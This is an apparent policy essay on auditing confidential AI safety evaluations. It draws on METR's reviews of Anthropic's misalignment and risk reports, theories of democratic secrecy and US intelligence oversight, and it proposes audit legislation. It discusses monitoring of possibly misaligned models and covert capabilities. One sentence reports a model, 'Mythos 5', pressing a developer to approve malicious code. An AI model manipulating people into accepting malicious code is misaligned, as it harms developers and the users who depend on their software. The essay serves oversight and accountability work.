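Auditors who recognise every flaw and read 20 of the 40 reviews do about as well as auditors who recognise half the flaws and read all 40. The weaker auditors still find only two of the four flawed reviews on average.

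The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the auditors' chances of missing each flaw are independent. Flaws in one office's work are likely to be similar. If all four flawed reviews left out the harness, auditors who did not know about harnesses would miss all four. If there is an even chance that the auditors lack that knowledge, the chance that they find nothing after reading all 40 reviews is 50 percent rather than 6 percent.

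Auditors can also wrongly criticise sound reviews. Suppose they recognise half the flawed reviews but criticise 5 percent of the 36 sound ones. On average, they would criticise two flawed reviews and 1.8 sound ones, and a reader who saw only the verdicts could not tell which were which. A clean verdict would be only modestly reassuring, because it would reduce the chance that a particular review was seriously flawed from 10 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

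### Can a verdict stand without its evidence?

METR's work for Anthropic is the best recent evidence on this question, although METR checked a company's assessment of its own models, not a government's. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave little credit to the company's safeguards or training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

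Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Disclosing this was useful because readers who could not see the examples learned that the missing material made the company look worse, and could read the public report more sceptically.

Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report. They could not have found a problem that the company had failed to notice or write down, much as the FAA's file on the 737 MAX contained no explanation of the danger of MCAS. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers who see only published reviews cannot judge whether a company would veto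 a more damaging one.

METR's assessment of research speed the following month was harder to convey without the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. An outside specialist would want to see the evidence before accepting such a subtle conclusion.

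METR limits the damage from redactions with little effort by telling readers whether a company made any and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers can then see which conclusions they have to take on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. For the October assessment, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

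In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) vouched for a secret finding of a different kind. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but would not name the algorithms. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse referred questions about the discovery's origin and secrecy to the NSA.

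Whitehouse's confirmation was more informative than a typical audit verdict because the question was simpler. A mathematical attack on a cipher either works or doesn't, and another team can check it by repeating it. People also knew what to do about it, since the agencies wanted organisations to move to newer encryption anyway. But Martin does not say whether the British agency had repeated the work or relied on the NSA's account. If it relied on the NSA, the two agencies' public statements were based on only one check.

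An auditor's verdict on an AI evaluation can be equally clear when the question is factual. An auditor can report that CAISI tested the wrong version of a model, or found a dangerous flaw and told nobody, without describing the flaw. Readers will learn much less from a statement that CAISI "reasonably" judged a model safe.

### Why should anyone believe a secret overseer?

Some policies that a democracy may want work only in secret, but citizens cannot hold officials to account for what they know nothing about. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a government may keep a policy secret only if the public can debate and approve the decision to do so. For example, citizens can approve of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars they are.

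On this view, confidential AI evaluation could be legitimate if a legislature openly decided what the testing office must examine, which results it may withhold, who can read them and when the secrecy ends. The current American arrangement does not meet this standard. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not releasing it, and the public cannot approve rules it is not allowed to read.

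Rahul Sagar, another political theorist, raised a deeper objection in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Citizens may approve of an arrangement for secrecy but have no way to tell whether the overseers are using it well. The overseers must keep the same secrets as the agency, so outsiders may be unable to tell a diligent committee from one that has grown too friendly with the agency. Sagar concluded that the public depends in practice on leaks, which troubled him because leakers are unelected and choose what to reveal.

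Since the 1970s, each chamber of the US Congress has had a committee that can read intelligence agencies' secret files. After the September 2001 attacks, the government told a few congressional leaders that the NSA was intercepting some communications without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard, because he could not consult staff or lawyers. The public learned about the programme only when the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

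Ten years after Rockefeller's letter, Senator Ron Wyden knew from serving on the intelligence committee that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans, and the director answered "No, sir". Wyden could not contradict him without revealing a secret, although the Constitution would have protected him from prosecution if he had revealed it in the Senate. The contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme that June, and Congress ended it in 2015.

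The Senate committee did better when it investigated the CIA's interrogation of prisoners. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages, and in 2014 it published a summary of about 500 pages. The committee concluded that the harsh methods had not been an effective way to get information and that the CIA had misled its overseers. The full report remains secret. But even this inquiry began after the press reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

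Sagar is therefore right that secret oversight failed to alert the public in these cases. Full access helped little when the overseers had no staff or could not discuss what they learned. The interrogation inquiry took more than five years, but it shows that overseers can learn a great deal when they have specialists, time and permission to publish a summary.

One reply to Sagar is that much of what AI overseers vouch for is eventually released, and anyone can then test it, which no outsider could do with the NSA's programme. GAO, for example, tested four chatbots. If auditors approve a review that missed an obvious weakness, researchers may discover it within weeks. Outside testing doesn't help with models that a developer uses only internally, or with versions that have no safeguards. A weaker reply is to give rival overseers the same access, so that one can expose another's failure. Rivalry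 between political parties helps only when they disagree, and leaders of both parties had supported the collection of telephone records.

The public can also judge auditors by their record. METR had a reason to please Anthropic, which controlled its access, but still published conclusions the company would not have liked. The public has much more reason to believe an auditor that sometimes criticises the agency, and turns out to be right when the files are eventually opened, than one that never finds anything wrong. When an auditor never finds fault, the agency may be excellent or the auditor may be useless.

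### Who acts on the verdict?

METR has even less power than the public audit bodies because no legislature backs it, but its reviews have sometimes led to corrections. It reviewed a February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, then a revised version in March, and expected the public report to be updated to match the revision (METR, 2026). A better report is a real but small consequence, since METR could not have delayed the model's release.

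Any consequence of an audit also has to come quickly. If an AI audit were delayed as long as the drug and aircraft audits were, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time the verdict came. The audit could still improve how the office tested the next model, but it would come too late to protect users of the one audited. An auditor who finds an unreported danger should therefore be able to warn the developer, ministers and the relevant legislative committee immediately, before the full report is finished.

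### An audit that could work

A law could address most of these weaknesses with seven requirements. The periods below are suggestions, but the law should set a fixed period for each.

| Requirement | What the law would provide |
|---|---|
| A duty to keep records | The office saves its prompts, complete outputs, test plans and notes of every conversation that affects a result. The developer keeps a working copy of the tested version for two years. |
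| Protected dissent | Any tester can put an objection in the file, and managers cannot remove it. Auditors can interview staff without managers or lawyers from the office. |
| Technical staff | The audit team includes people who have run similar tests and have no financial tie to the developer. They can repeat some tests. |
| Fixed deadlines | Auditors publish a first verdict within 60 days of a model's release and a full one within six months, even if the office has not answered every question. |
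| A public verdict | Auditors report what they examined, what they could not see, where they disagreed and whether the secret evidence supports the public account. The office must answer each recommendation in writing. |
| A restricted annex | Authorised legislators from both the majority and the minority can read the evidence behind the verdict. |
| Later release | The annex becomes public after two years, except for passages that the auditors, not the office, find still dangerous. |

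The duty to keep records has to include the model because auditors may need to run tests that the transcripts don't cover. A stored copy without safeguards would be valuable to a thief, so the developer should hold it and let the auditors use it on the developer's premises. Testing a copy would also avoid the problem that the Commerce Department's inspector general had when AT&T would not agree to tests of its live network.

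With only about 40 reviews, auditors could read all of them and spend most of their budget on specialists. They could then choose a few for closer study, some at random and some because a tester had objected or a manager had changed a conclusion.

Applying the detection arithmetic to a real audit requires knowing what share of flaws the auditors recognise. To measure this, the office could have a separate team prepare a few realistic files with serious flaws and mix them in with the genuine ones. The auditors would then publish how many they caught. If they caught five out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, but the estimate would improve as results accumulated over the years. The public would have some evidence of the auditors' skill without seeing any dangerous results. This would partly answer Sagar, though the auditors might learn to recognise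 artificial files.

Later release is a stronger answer, because auditors have reason to be careful if they know that specialists will eventually read their evidence. On the day of the verdict, they could publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Readers could then check that the document released two years later was the original. A government could still extend the secrecy, but it would have to do so openly.

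### What would only outside researchers catch?

Even a full-access audit would miss mistakes that the office and its auditors shared. Both would probably hire people with similar training, who might make the same assumption about how attackers behave. Outside researchers might ask about a danger that neither had thought to test for. People harmed by an evaluation may also notice the harm before any auditor does. For example, the developer whom Mythos 5 pressed to approve malicious code could have reported this without seeing AISI's file.

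Cotra gives other reasons to publish as much evidence as possible. Developers rarely share details privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry have less to gain from moving fast, and might accept different risks. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff prevent complete openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

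Redacted publication would provide some of these benefits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Readers can check whether the claims, if true, would support the conclusion without seeing the secret evidence. But METR's reading of the withheld examples showed that a redacted report can also give too favourable an impression, which readers cannot detect. Redacted publication and auditing therefore work better together, because outsiders can check the published reasoning and the auditor can tell them whether the missing passages would change their minds.

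Delayed publication would eventually let outsiders check everything, but too late to prevent harm from the model in question. The right delay depends on what the document contains. A method for getting past one model's safeguards may work on its successors, so it should stay secret until developers have shown it no longer works on models in use. Details of the encryption weakness could wait until vulnerable systems have moved to newer methods, which Britain wants its highest-priority systems to do by the end of 2030. A disagreement among testers about whether they had enough time would usually not help an attacker, so the office could publish it on the day of the verdict.
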